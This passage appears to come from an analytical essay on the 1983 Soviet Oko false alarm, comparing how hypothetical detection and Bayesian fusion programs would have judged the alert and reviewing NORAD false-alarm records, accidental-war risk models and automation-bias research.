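The simplest program would compare the number of launches with a fixed minimum. An engineer could have calculated that minimum from the number of Soviet silos. Planners often assign two warheads to a silo in case one fails, so destroying even a tenth of the silos would take 280 warheads, or more than 90 Minutemen with three warheads each. With a minimum of 90, the program would have displayed "too few for a first strike" after one reported launch and after five.

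But a massive attack also begins with a first detection. If the United States fired all its missiles together, they would appear within a minute or so, but it might stagger the launches so that the warheads arrived together. The program could therefore report only that it had detected too few missiles so far for a massive attack, which would be stronger evidence of a false alarm as time passed without further launches. Petrov faced the same difficulty. If he telephoned two minutes after the alarm, as he told TASS, he was assuming that the rest of an attack would already have started.

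A more elaborate program could have compared the report with a set of war plans, each listing the number of missiles, their launch sites and timing, and other expected events, such as bombers leaving their bases. Soviet military staff could have written the plans before 1983. After one launch, the program would have reported a possible accident or the possible start of a larger attack.

After five reported missiles, the program's result would have depended on which plans the staff had included. If they had shared the view in Petrov's briefings, every plan would have been a massive strike, and the program would have reported no match. If they had described American strategy more accurately by also including the limited strikes that Schlesinger announced, the program might have found a fairly good match and made the false alert more credible.

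A third program could learn from simulated attacks and simulated false alerts. Suppose its designers include 100 attacks with exactly five launches. If they assume that sensor faults occur independently, five false launches together will be very rare, and the simulations might include only one such false alert. A well-trained model would then give a five-launch report a score of about 100/101, or 0.99, in favour of an attack. If the designers realise that one patch of weather can cause several false launches, they might include 900 five-launch false alerts, and the score would drop to 0.10. The score would therefore depend on the designers' guess about how sensors fail, even if the model learned from thousands of simulated cases.

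| Program | After one launch | After five launches |
|---|---|---|
| Oko's rule, as Petrov described it | "Launch" | "Missile strike" |
| Fixed minimum of 90 | Too few so far | Too few so far |
| Comparison with war plans | An accident, or the start of something larger | No match, or a limited strike if the planners had included one |
| Model trained on simulations | Uncertain, since every simulated attack begins this way | Anything from a near-certain attack to a probable false alert |

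An officer could question the fixed minimum more easily than the trained model, because the minimum is a single number with a short calculation behind it. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig imagines an AI program's assessment in place of the missile counts on the American displays. He points out that telephoning a higher command centre might not help if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer.

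All three programs also need a roughly correct count. A working sensor would have been unlikely to show a massive launch as only five missiles. Oko saw the missile fields almost edge-on, so neighbouring plumes could have merged, but Malmstrom's silos were spread over an area more than 200 km across, the width of about 70 of the 3 km squares that the sensor may have been able to distinguish. Missiles rising from all the silos should have produced dozens of separate spots.

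### The erratic counts of June 1980

A missile count can also be impossible, and a program can detect that much more easily than an implausible strategy. The faulty American chip that put twos into NORAD's messages produced several impossible counts. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, lists most of them.

| Date and command post | Missiles displayed | What a program could have noticed |
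|---|---|---|
| 28 May, Strategic Air Command | 2,020 for six seconds | The Soviet Union had only about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles |
| 28 May, backup command centre in Maryland | 9,000, also briefly | This was more than all Soviet long-range missiles |
| 3 June, Strategic Air Command | 2, then 200, then none, then 2,020 | Missiles in flight don't disappear and come back |
| 3 June, Pentagon | 220, all of which had supposedly landed | The alert was about 15 minutes old, half an intercontinental missile's flight time |
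| 6 June, three command posts | 2,000, 6 and 2,020 | One attack can't have three sizes |

A consistency check could have caught these errors without any theory of Soviet strategy, using a few rules such as "the count must not suddenly fall to zero" and "the command posts must agree". The fixed minimum would have made matters worse, because 200, 2,000 and 9,000 are all large enough for a first strike.

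The 1983 alert had the opposite pattern. The missile count rose from one to five without any inconsistency, so a consistency check would have found nothing wrong.

After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD tried an automatic check of its own, installing software to recognise a repeat of the error. Brown reports that the software did not immediately identify the error when it recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The memo doesn't include details of what the software tested. A rule that looked only for stray twos would have missed the counts of 6 and 9,000, and Podvig notes that the official explanation doesn't quite account for either count. NORAD later added programs that traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input.

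Recognising bad data did not end the alert either. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that no sensor had detected anything. According to Podvig's reconstruction, NORAD had judged the data false by 2.40 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, 15 minutes after the alarm began. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Podvig suggests that an option on the officers' checklists for not trusting the display might have helped. Officers in 1983 might similarly have read a plausibility warning and carried on unless their procedure included a response to it.

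Some false alarms are consistent and plausible. As the title of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests, the American test data of November 1979 would have passed any such check, because someone had designed it to resemble an attack. A model trained on simulated attacks might even have rated it unusually likely to be real. One of the Russian terminals in the 2012 photographs has a separate light for "imitation", presumably to identify data from training exercises.

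### One rocket over Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The Russian radar at Olenegorsk detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. A program that judged attacks by their size would have correctly dismissed the single rocket at once.

Russian officers still had reason to worry about a single missile. Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket's burnt-out third stage rose over the radar's horizon behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would trail the rest of it. The nosecone also came off at a similar height and speed. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main Minuteman fields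 would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have exploded its warheads at high altitude to blind the radars before a larger attack. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* describes a related fear that the electromagnetic pulse from one such explosion would disrupt Russia's command system.

Accounts differ on how seriously Moscow took the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal that connects the president with military commanders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin only saw a demonstration of the terminal the day after the launch.

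Forden and colleagues think the Russian leaders could rule out a larger attack from the American missile fields because their satellites showed no launches there. Without this evidence from a second sensor, the small number of missiles would not have been reassuring. A list of planned launches would have been an even simpler check. Norway had announced this launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

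The fear of a blinding strike fits the 1983 alert less well. Such a strike has to arrive well before the main attack, but missiles from Montana would have taken half an hour, and Oko would have reported them near the start of their flight. Submarine missiles could have arrived much sooner. A program with a blinding strike among its war plans could therefore have rated five launches from Montana as a poor match.

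### Small attacks that could be real

American officers did not dismiss warnings of only a few missiles. Hart and Goldwater list four "threat assessment conferences" from January 1979 to June 1980, in which senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined the discussion of a possible attack. Two of the four concerned very few missiles. One, in October 1979, followed a false launch report from the Mount Hebo radar. The other, in March 1980, took place after the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise.

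*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1980), explains why the March launches caused concern. Launches from that area were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The direction of that missile mattered more than the number of launches. Oko could not have supported the same judgment in 1983 because it gave so little information about where a missile was going.

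The Soviet Union had particular reason to fear a small strike on its leaders. According to Podvig, it had backup command posts for such a strike, and the preliminary command would have authorised at least one of them to order a launch under certain conditions, including the loss of the leadership. If a program had suppressed a real alert about five missiles heading for Moscow, the leaders might have died before sending that command, which could have disrupted the Soviet response.

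An accidental launch is a different case. Soviet leaders would have wanted to know about even a single missile, although Podvig thinks they might not have retaliated against it. They could have contacted Washington and warned people to take shelter. Moscow also had a few dozen interceptor missiles, which had some chance of stopping a very small attack and almost none of stopping a massive one.

Leaders can set a minimum attack size for retaliation and still believe warnings of smaller attacks. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Podvig quotes, refers to the size of an attack only for some weapons. The 2020 version allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons after reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies, with no minimum number. The 2024 version kept that condition and added a separate one for a "massive launch" of air and space weapons. Neither condition requires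 a warning system to ignore small attacks.

Suppressing alerts below a minimum number of launches would also invite attacks just under that number. With a minimum of 90, the United States could have fired 89 Minutemen carrying 267 warheads without setting off the siren. The Soviets might have kept the number secret for a while, but an attacker could have guessed that five missiles would not set it off. The program should therefore only have added a note, such as "five launches, too few so far for a first strike", and let the alarm continue up the chain of command, much as Petrov's call did.

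### If more clouds had caught the sun

Forden and colleagues suppose that each report came from a different cloud. If so, the number five was an accident of the weather, and a different pattern of clouds could have produced one report or many more.

Forden argues that if the reflection had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have mistakenly launched its missiles. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes that unlikely, because the leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions. But the General Staff would have had a much stronger reason to ask them for the preliminary command.

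Nobody has shown that Oko could have produced hundreds of false launches at once. The software would have had to mistake many separate bright patches for rockets. But 90 false launches would have been enough to pass the fixed minimum, which would then have supported the alert instead of correctly casting doubt on it. The comparison with war plans would probably have found a good match with a massive strike. A model trained on simulations would probably also have accepted the alert, unless its designers had simulated many misleading clouds at once.

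Petrov's argument would have failed too, because the attack would have been the size he had been briefed to expect. He would still have had his other reasons for doubt.

Some evidence against the alert would have remained. A program that could locate launches precisely enough could have flagged the alert if Oko had reported more launches from Malmstrom than the base's 200 silos could produce. Testing whether each bright spot was climbing would have been more reliable, because the result would not have depended on how many clouds Oko mistook for missiles.

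## Combining the evidence into a probability

Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. A fusion program could have calculated its own odds by combining the alarm with the sun's position, the lack of radar detections and the small number of missiles. This takes only a few multiplications, which any computer of 1983 could have done at once, but finding the right numbers to multiply is much harder.

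Bayes' rule, which dates from the 18th century, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article for intelligence analysts, sets it out in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an attack is real, divided by its probability if there is no attack. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Odds of 1 to 4 equal a probability of 1 in 5.

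### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an attack begins on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years, and a detector catches every attack but raises a false alert on one ordinary day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, it will raise about 100 false alerts and one true one. The chance that any given alert is real is therefore only about 1%, even though the detector is right on 99.9% of days, because attacks are so rare. Since the detector already catches every attack, a better one would help only by raising fewer false alerts.

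A machine's stated confidence may not account for the base rate of attacks. Borning (1987) writes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that when an American radar mistook the rising moon for missiles in 1960, the warning system indicated an attack with 99.9% certainty. If that meant a harmless object would produce such a signal only once in a thousand times, the likelihood ratio was about 1,000. With a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of an attack would still have been only about 1%. Oko's "highest" reliability rating may have had the same limitation.

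The best public figures on false alerts are American. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, cites a Center for Defense Information total of 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, more than 5% of them serious enough to need a second look. Most of these indications, which averaged about seven a day, were much milder than false alarms.

It almost certainly comes from NORAD's records of conferences between command posts. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, reproduces those records for 1977 to 1983.

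| Type of conference | Total, 1977–83 | Range in a single year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 17,796 | 1,009 to 3,815 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 999 | 43 to 255 |
| Threat assessment | 6 | 0 to 2 |

The number of routine conferences is 2,988 short of 20,784, and 2,988 would be a normal number for 1984. The 5% figure also fits, because another 41 possible threats in 1984 would bring their share above 5% of the total.

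Hart and Goldwater explain that the routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Either a sensor had picked up a physical phenomenon, or staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce unusual data. Marsh notes that NORAD did not class the routine conferences as false alarms. Even the six threat assessment conferences were not all false alarms in the ordinary sense, because one followed the real Soviet training launches of March 1980.

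An alert's likelihood ratio depends heavily on what counts as an alert. In 1983 NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats. If they came at random, about half of all days had at least one, so another would have had a ratio of about 2. Threat assessment conferences came about once in 14 months, so one of those could have had a ratio of about 400. Nobody has published a comparable count for Oko. Podvig finds that alarms reached the Soviet General Staff "with some regularity", and if Oko raised one false alert a month, the ratio for an Oko alert was at most about 30.

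### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The prior odds that an attack begins on a given day are 1 to 100,000 in calm times and 1 to 100 in a crisis in which leaders fear an attack. Oko's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Three other pieces of evidence have ratios below 1: a working second sensor that should have detected an attack by now has detected nothing (0.05), only five missiles have appeared (0.1), and the sun is in a position to cause reflections (0.02).

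| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds in calm times | Odds in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Oko's alarm | 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Silent second sensor | 0.05 | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Only five missiles | 0.1 | 1 to 20,000 | 1 to 20 |
| Sun alignment | 0.02 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

The program would have given strong reason to doubt the alert in both cases. But the two columns always differ by a factor of 1,000, so whether we assume calm or crisis affects the result as much as the alarm does.

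The ratio of 0.02 for the sun is too low for the broad lighting test, which would have caught the alert that night. That test would have flagged about five hours of every day. An attack at a random hour would fall within those hours 21% of the time, so the ratio could not be lower than 0.21 even if every false alert fell within them too. With a ratio of 0.21, the crisis odds end at about 1 to 95. A ratio of 0.02 requires a test that flags less than half an hour a day, and a test that narrow would probably have missed the alert.

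The other ratios are no more certain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence to estimate them from. If all four ratios in the crisis column were too low by a factor of three, the final odds would be about 1 to 12 instead of 1 to 1,000.

According to *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, critics of the method object that analysts will never agree on the exact number to give a piece of evidence. Its supporters answer that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but their disagreement is harder to see. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, though the resulting probability should still be treated as approximate.

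### An attacker who knows the program

The example assumes that an attacker would not choose the timing or size of an attack to fool the program. An attacker who knew about the program could launch when the sun was where it could cause a false alert, and fire only a few missiles. If the Soviets thought this likely, the sun's position would no longer be evidence against an attack, and its ratio would rise to 1. The ratio for five missiles might rise to 0.5.

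| Crisis case | Second sensor | Five missiles | Sun | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Attacker exploits the sun and strikes small | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Original example, first minutes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 to 50 |
| Same attacker, first minutes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 to 1 |

With such an attacker, the same alert in the same crisis has a 20% chance of being real. Almost all the remaining doubt comes from the second sensor, because an attacker can choose when to launch and how many missiles to use but can't easily hide them from a working radar.

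In the first minutes, no radar could yet have detected an attack, so radar silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are still 50 to 1 against an attack if the attacker is careless, but 5 to 1 in favour if the attacker is careful. Even the 50 to 1 figure is optimistic, because a low missile count is weak evidence so early. The program would therefore have been least reliable when Petrov made his call.

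### Cues with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when an attack is real and when it is not. Otherwise, each new ratio must account for the evidence already counted.

If a program treated Oko's five launch reports as independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, it would multiply them into a combined ratio of a million billion. In calm times, that would turn odds of 1 to 100,000 into 10 billion to 1 in favour of an attack. This would be badly wrong if the same sunlight caused all five reports, because each later report was very likely once the first had appeared. The last four should then have had ratios close to 1.

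Evidence against an attack can mislead a program in the same way. Multiplying the three reassuring ratios in the example gives 0.0001, but this assumes that a real attack would show all three signs only by coincidence. Suppose one attack in 100 is deliberately small, timed to the sun and accompanied by sabotage that blinds the second sensor while leaving it apparently working. Then the combined ratio can't be below 0.01, even if every false alert shows all three signs. At that minimum, the crisis odds end at about 1 to 10, a hundred times higher than simple multiplication gives.

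Fear can also link pieces of evidence that have separate causes. Borning retells an episode from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Multiplying four ratios, one for each report, would have produced strong evidence for war. But tense observers are more likely to mistake swans for jets, so the calculation would have counted the crisis once in the prior and again in every report.

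An engineer in 1983 could have avoided most of this error by grouping reports that might share a cause and giving each group one likelihood ratio. That would have required a list of possible shared causes, which might not have included sunlight reflecting off several clouds.

### What odds justify acting

A probability alone does not tell anyone what to do. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false alert and *M* the harm from failing to act on a real attack. Acting causes less expected harm than not acting when

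odds of an attack > *F* / *M*

If missing an attack would be 1,000 times as bad as acting on a false alert, the threshold for acting is 1 to 1,000 odds of an attack. If acting on a false alert would be 100 times as bad as missing an attack, the threshold is 100 to 1.

The probability of attack needed to justify an action depends on the action. Passing an alert to the next command post does little harm if the alert is false, so even a very low probability can justify it. NORAD's conferences followed this pattern, with hundreds of low-level discussions of possible threats and only six that brought in the most senior officers. Hart and Goldwater describe the continuing problem of making the sensors sensitive enough not to miss a launch without flooding the system with irrelevant data.

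The threshold for launching missiles is much higher because acting on a false alert would start a nuclear war. The harm from waiting is only the difference an immediate launch would make, since the incoming warheads would explode either way. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who believed that could reasonably wait even at odds of 5 to 1 that the attack was real. A leader who expected to lose all means of retaliation would set the threshold lower.

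No dataset can settle how bad these outcomes would be. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there are no results to measure. Even a perfect forecast of the deaths would not settle how much foreign lives should count, or whether retaliation is worth anything once deterrence has failed. Those are political and moral decisions, and whoever set a program's fixed threshold would be making them.

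*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's choice between warning a leader now and waiting for more evidence, taking into account the time needed to respond. For the careful attacker, waiting for the radars could change the odds from 5 to 1 in favour of an attack to 4 to 1 against. But leaders who intended to launch on warning might not have had the quarter of an hour that waiting required.

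### Who sets the prior

Petrov's estimate of 50-50 shows how much depends on the prior. In the example, the alarm and the small number of missiles have a combined likelihood ratio of 100, so someone who ended at even odds must have started at 1 to 100, the figure for a feared crisis. If Petrov thought Oko was less reliable than it is in the example, he must have started with higher odds of an attack. But "50-50" probably just meant that he didn't know.

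A fusion program would have needed a specific prior probability of attack, which its designers might have taken from the intelligence services. The Soviet Union had a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", that looked for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. According to Blank, in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, an essay on military AI, RYAN included a computer model with 40,000 military, political and economic factors. More than 200 KGB employees entered the data, which included 292 indicators that agents reported from abroad, such as activity in the White House car park and the amount of blood in blood banks.

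The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Blank writes that Soviet leaders considered 70% or more stable, and that the figure had fallen to 45% by 1983. These details come from a modern commentator rather than Soviet records, so they warrant caution. The KGB's search for signs of an attack is better documented, by Andropov's 1981 instruction, but the instruction does not confirm what the computer calculated.

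There is no evidence that anyone connected RYAN to the warning system. If someone had, RYAN might have raised the estimated chance of an attack on the night Oko failed. The size of the increase would have depended on how a ratio of military strength was converted into a probability of war, and nobody could have tested that conversion.

The prior also depends on the period it covers. If a one-in-four chance of an attack within a year is spread evenly, the odds on any given day are about 1 to 1,300. All the evidence in the example would lower those odds to about 1 to 13,000. A programmer who mistakenly used the one-in-four chance as the prior for that night alone would have entered odds of 1 to 3 and got 1 to 30.

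RYAN's inputs were also poor evidence. Blank says that most KGB officers abroad thought Moscow was being paranoid, but reported what they believed their leaders wanted to hear. The leaders would then have received their own fears back as apparently independent intelligence.

The American system had a similar weakness. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quotes Blair's description of NORAD as in effect giving equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could provide one positive sign and a false alarm from a single sensor could provide the second. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. In Bayesian terms, a feared crisis and an alarm together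 do make an attack likely, with odds of 10 to 1 in the example. But a rule that only counts positive signs gives no weight to a working radar that detects nothing.

In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) only partly accepts the argument that good relations between countries protect them because nobody would believe a warning in peacetime. A sudden crisis can change how leaders see another country, and a sufficiently serious false alarm can do so by itself.

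Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* reproduces a passage in which Blair writes that even analysts who reason correctly typically need ten or twenty reviews before their perceptions match reality. A missile alert allows time for very few. A safer program would have displayed the combined likelihood ratio of the sensor evidence, with a table of the resulting odds for several priors, and left the choice of prior to the leadership. The officers could then have seen whether a frightening result came from the sensor data or from political assumptions in the prior.

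### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have used NORAD's conference counts to estimate how often false alarms could lead to war. They estimate the long-run risk of a mistaken launch, which is different from the probability that a particular alert is real. Their results vary widely, largely because of different assumptions about independence and which events count.

Marsh compared a policy of firing after one type of sensor reported an attack with a policy of firing only after satellites and radar agreed. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year, based on the six threat assessment conferences. Under the first policy, the expected time to an accidental war could be as short as a year if the president was willing to launch on a low-confidence assessment.

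Under the second policy, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the assumed time to carry out a launch order. For a 30-minute missile flight, the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Marsh concluded that the expected wait was at least 19,467 years.

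That reassuring figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two types of sensor produce false alarms independently. If a shared fault caused one in every 100 false alarms to appear on both, the expected wait would fall to about a century.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a far more alarming result in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning during a lengthy crisis, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. In their approach, the danger comes from an alarm that officers can't resolve before leaders must decide.

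A simple calculation shows how frequent minor alarms can add up to a large risk. At the 1983 rate, NORAD would hold about 21 conferences on possible threats in a 30-day crisis. Suppose that the time needed to resolve each alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 3.5 minutes, and that leaders have 12 minutes. The chance that a given alarm remains unresolved is *e*^(−12/3.5), or about 3%. The chance that at least one of the 21 remains unresolved is about half. Wallace and colleagues may have used different inputs.

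The same assumptions imply that about 32 of the 999 conferences from 1977 to 1983 should have lasted more than 12 minutes. NORAD held only six threat assessment conferences in that period. Some long conferences may never have looked dangerous, but the comparison suggests that counting every long one as a possible cause of war exaggerates the risk.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built the most detailed of these models in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They drew a tree of the events that would have to combine for the United States or Russia to launch by mistake, then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. The mean estimate was a 2% chance a year, the median was 0.9%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1% and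 the median to 0.3%.

Some of the model's inputs rest on little or no evidence. The model applies American false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 to both countries, and assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures work much like American ones. It takes one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate, based on an estimate by Hellman. Barrett and colleagues had no cases from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch after a top-level false alarm in a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They had one case for calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when leaders decided not to launch. Adding that case to the same starting assumption gives an average chance of one in three.

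That single case is doubtful too, since Podvig questions whether Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the alarm. If Podvig is also right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions, the model overestimates the Soviet part of the risk. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, but also say that the model leaves out many ways a war could start. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

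The absence of an accidental war in the 37 years before the study does little to narrow the range. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 47%, so this is weak evidence against that figure. At 7% a year, the chance would have been about 7%, which makes the top of the range harder to believe.

Hellman argues that an estimate can be useful for judging nuclear deterrence even if it is accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Barrett and colleagues found a range slightly wider than that. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later paper for the RAND Corporation, Barrett writes that the United States does not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

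## How a confident machine verdict affects human doubt

Most of the checks described so far would have sent a message to the duty officer, Petrov. A correct message would have given him better grounds for his doubt. But a newer and more respected program might also have mistaken the reflection for five missiles, and Petrov might then have reported them as real.

Petrov doubted the alert partly because Oko was new and had a poor record. A more reliable system would have deserved more trust and removed that reason for doubt. In the earlier example of a detector with 100 false alerts for every true one, eliminating 99 of those false alerts would raise the chance that an alert is real from about 1% to 50%, but an alert would come only about once in 137 years. Almost no officer would ever see one, and anyone who did would have only drills and years without an alert to judge it by. The remaining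 false alert would probably look very convincing, because it would have got past every improvement.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead an officer to make an error of commission, such as reporting the five launches as real because the computer did, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a real missile on the monitor because no siren had sounded.

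The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, uses Petrov's case to argue that nominal human control is not enough, because more automation tends to make human decisions worse. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) warns that assuming any human overseer can supervise such complex systems could be disastrous. But Petrov overruled the machine, so his case can't show how often other people would fail to do so.

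### The lumberjack effect

The more of a task a machine takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. One likely reason is that people stop keeping track of the situation themselves.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks such as directing air traffic and controlling industrial processes. The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (0.51), while performance after a breakdown got worse (−0.34). The second figure comes from nine of the experiments, five of which found a decline.

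The trade-off looked steepest where the machine went from only analysing the situation to also choosing an action. Across the experiments that included this step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured it. This is a modest reason for a warning display to give an assessment, such as "probable launch", without an instruction, such as "report an attack".

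In Petrov's case, the system's reliability matters more than its degree of automation. The two are different, since a siren that is right more often still does the same job. The evidence on both is similar, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

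Breakdowns in the 18 experiments were also easier to notice than Oko's error, because the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. Oko kept running and issued a false alert.

Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect holds for trained staff in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign of it among professional crews in a simulated nuclear power plant. Wickens and colleagues object that in that study a plant valve failed while the software helping the crews kept working. If so, the study didn't test what happens when the automated system itself is wrong, as Oko was. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real workplaces is still unsettled.

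### Four messages about the same signal

Suppose that a second program had analysed the signal that night and displayed its own message next to Oko's alarm. If the program would show that message in a share *a* of real attacks and a share *b* of the false alerts that had already fooled Oko, Bayes' rule turns Petrov's 50-50 into a chance of attack of

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

An officer who sees "attack, 99%" cannot tell from the display how often the program repeats Oko's mistakes, but the chance of an attack depends on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance is 50% before the program runs and that the program shows this message in 99% of real attacks. If it also shows the message for only one in 100 of Oko's false alerts, the chance rises to 99%. If it does so for half of them, perhaps because it uses the same infrared data, the chance rises to about 66%. If it does so for all of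 them, the message adds no information and the chance stays at about 50%.

"Probable reflection" could be stronger evidence. If the program displays it for 90% of these false alerts and 1% of real attacks, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%. If the program displays it for 10% of real attacks instead of 1%, the chance falls only to 10%.

| Message | Chance of attack, starting from 50% | What an officer would probably do | Main danger |
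|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack, 99%" | 50% to 99% | Report an attack | The program has repeated Oko's mistake |
| "Attack, unfamiliar signal" | About 50% | Report the alarm as doubtful and look for other evidence | The officer treats "unfamiliar" as "false" in a real attack |
| "Probable reflection" | 1% to 10% | Report a false alert | The program has mislabelled a real missile |
| Oko's "missile strike" beside a second program's "probable reflection" | 1% to 10% | Examine the picture and pass on both verdicts | The officer loses time, or picks the verdict that fits the procedure |

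The third column is a judgement, because nobody appears to have tested these four messages on missile-warning officers.

A verdict of "Attack, 99%" would have been the hardest for Petrov to resist. He told his superiors that the computer had failed, and with this verdict he would have had to argue that two programs had failed in the same way. He could still have argued that a real attack would involve more missiles, but that was a belief about American strategy, and the 99% would have looked like a measurement. He would also have been personally responsible for any mistake if he overruled the display.

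If the program had displayed "attack, unfamiliar signal", Petrov would have known that it had been trained on little similar data. That would have been a reason to rely more on the visual picture and the radars, but not to call the alert false, because a real mass attack would also have been unfamiliar.

A correct machine verdict of "probable reflection" would have given Petrov the physical explanation he lacked. It might have helped other officers even more. If his colleagues were as inclined to accept a computer's verdict as he thought, they would probably have accepted a correct one too, and the outcome would have depended less on who was on duty.

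The fourth case uses the same evidence as the third, but Oko's alarm remains on the screen as a competing verdict. This would encourage an officer to look for the cause of the disagreement. But Petrov remembered a protocol that based the decision on Oko's readouts, and under that protocol many officers would probably have followed Oko. The procedure would need to include instructions for when the programs disagree.

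### Experiments with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft, whose features were partly or fully hidden.

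In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, where it peaked, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often, 18% of the time after a perfect score compared with over 25% after a score of zero.

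These rates don't measure automation bias directly, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Kahn and colleagues separated automation bias from good use of advice in a later study. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

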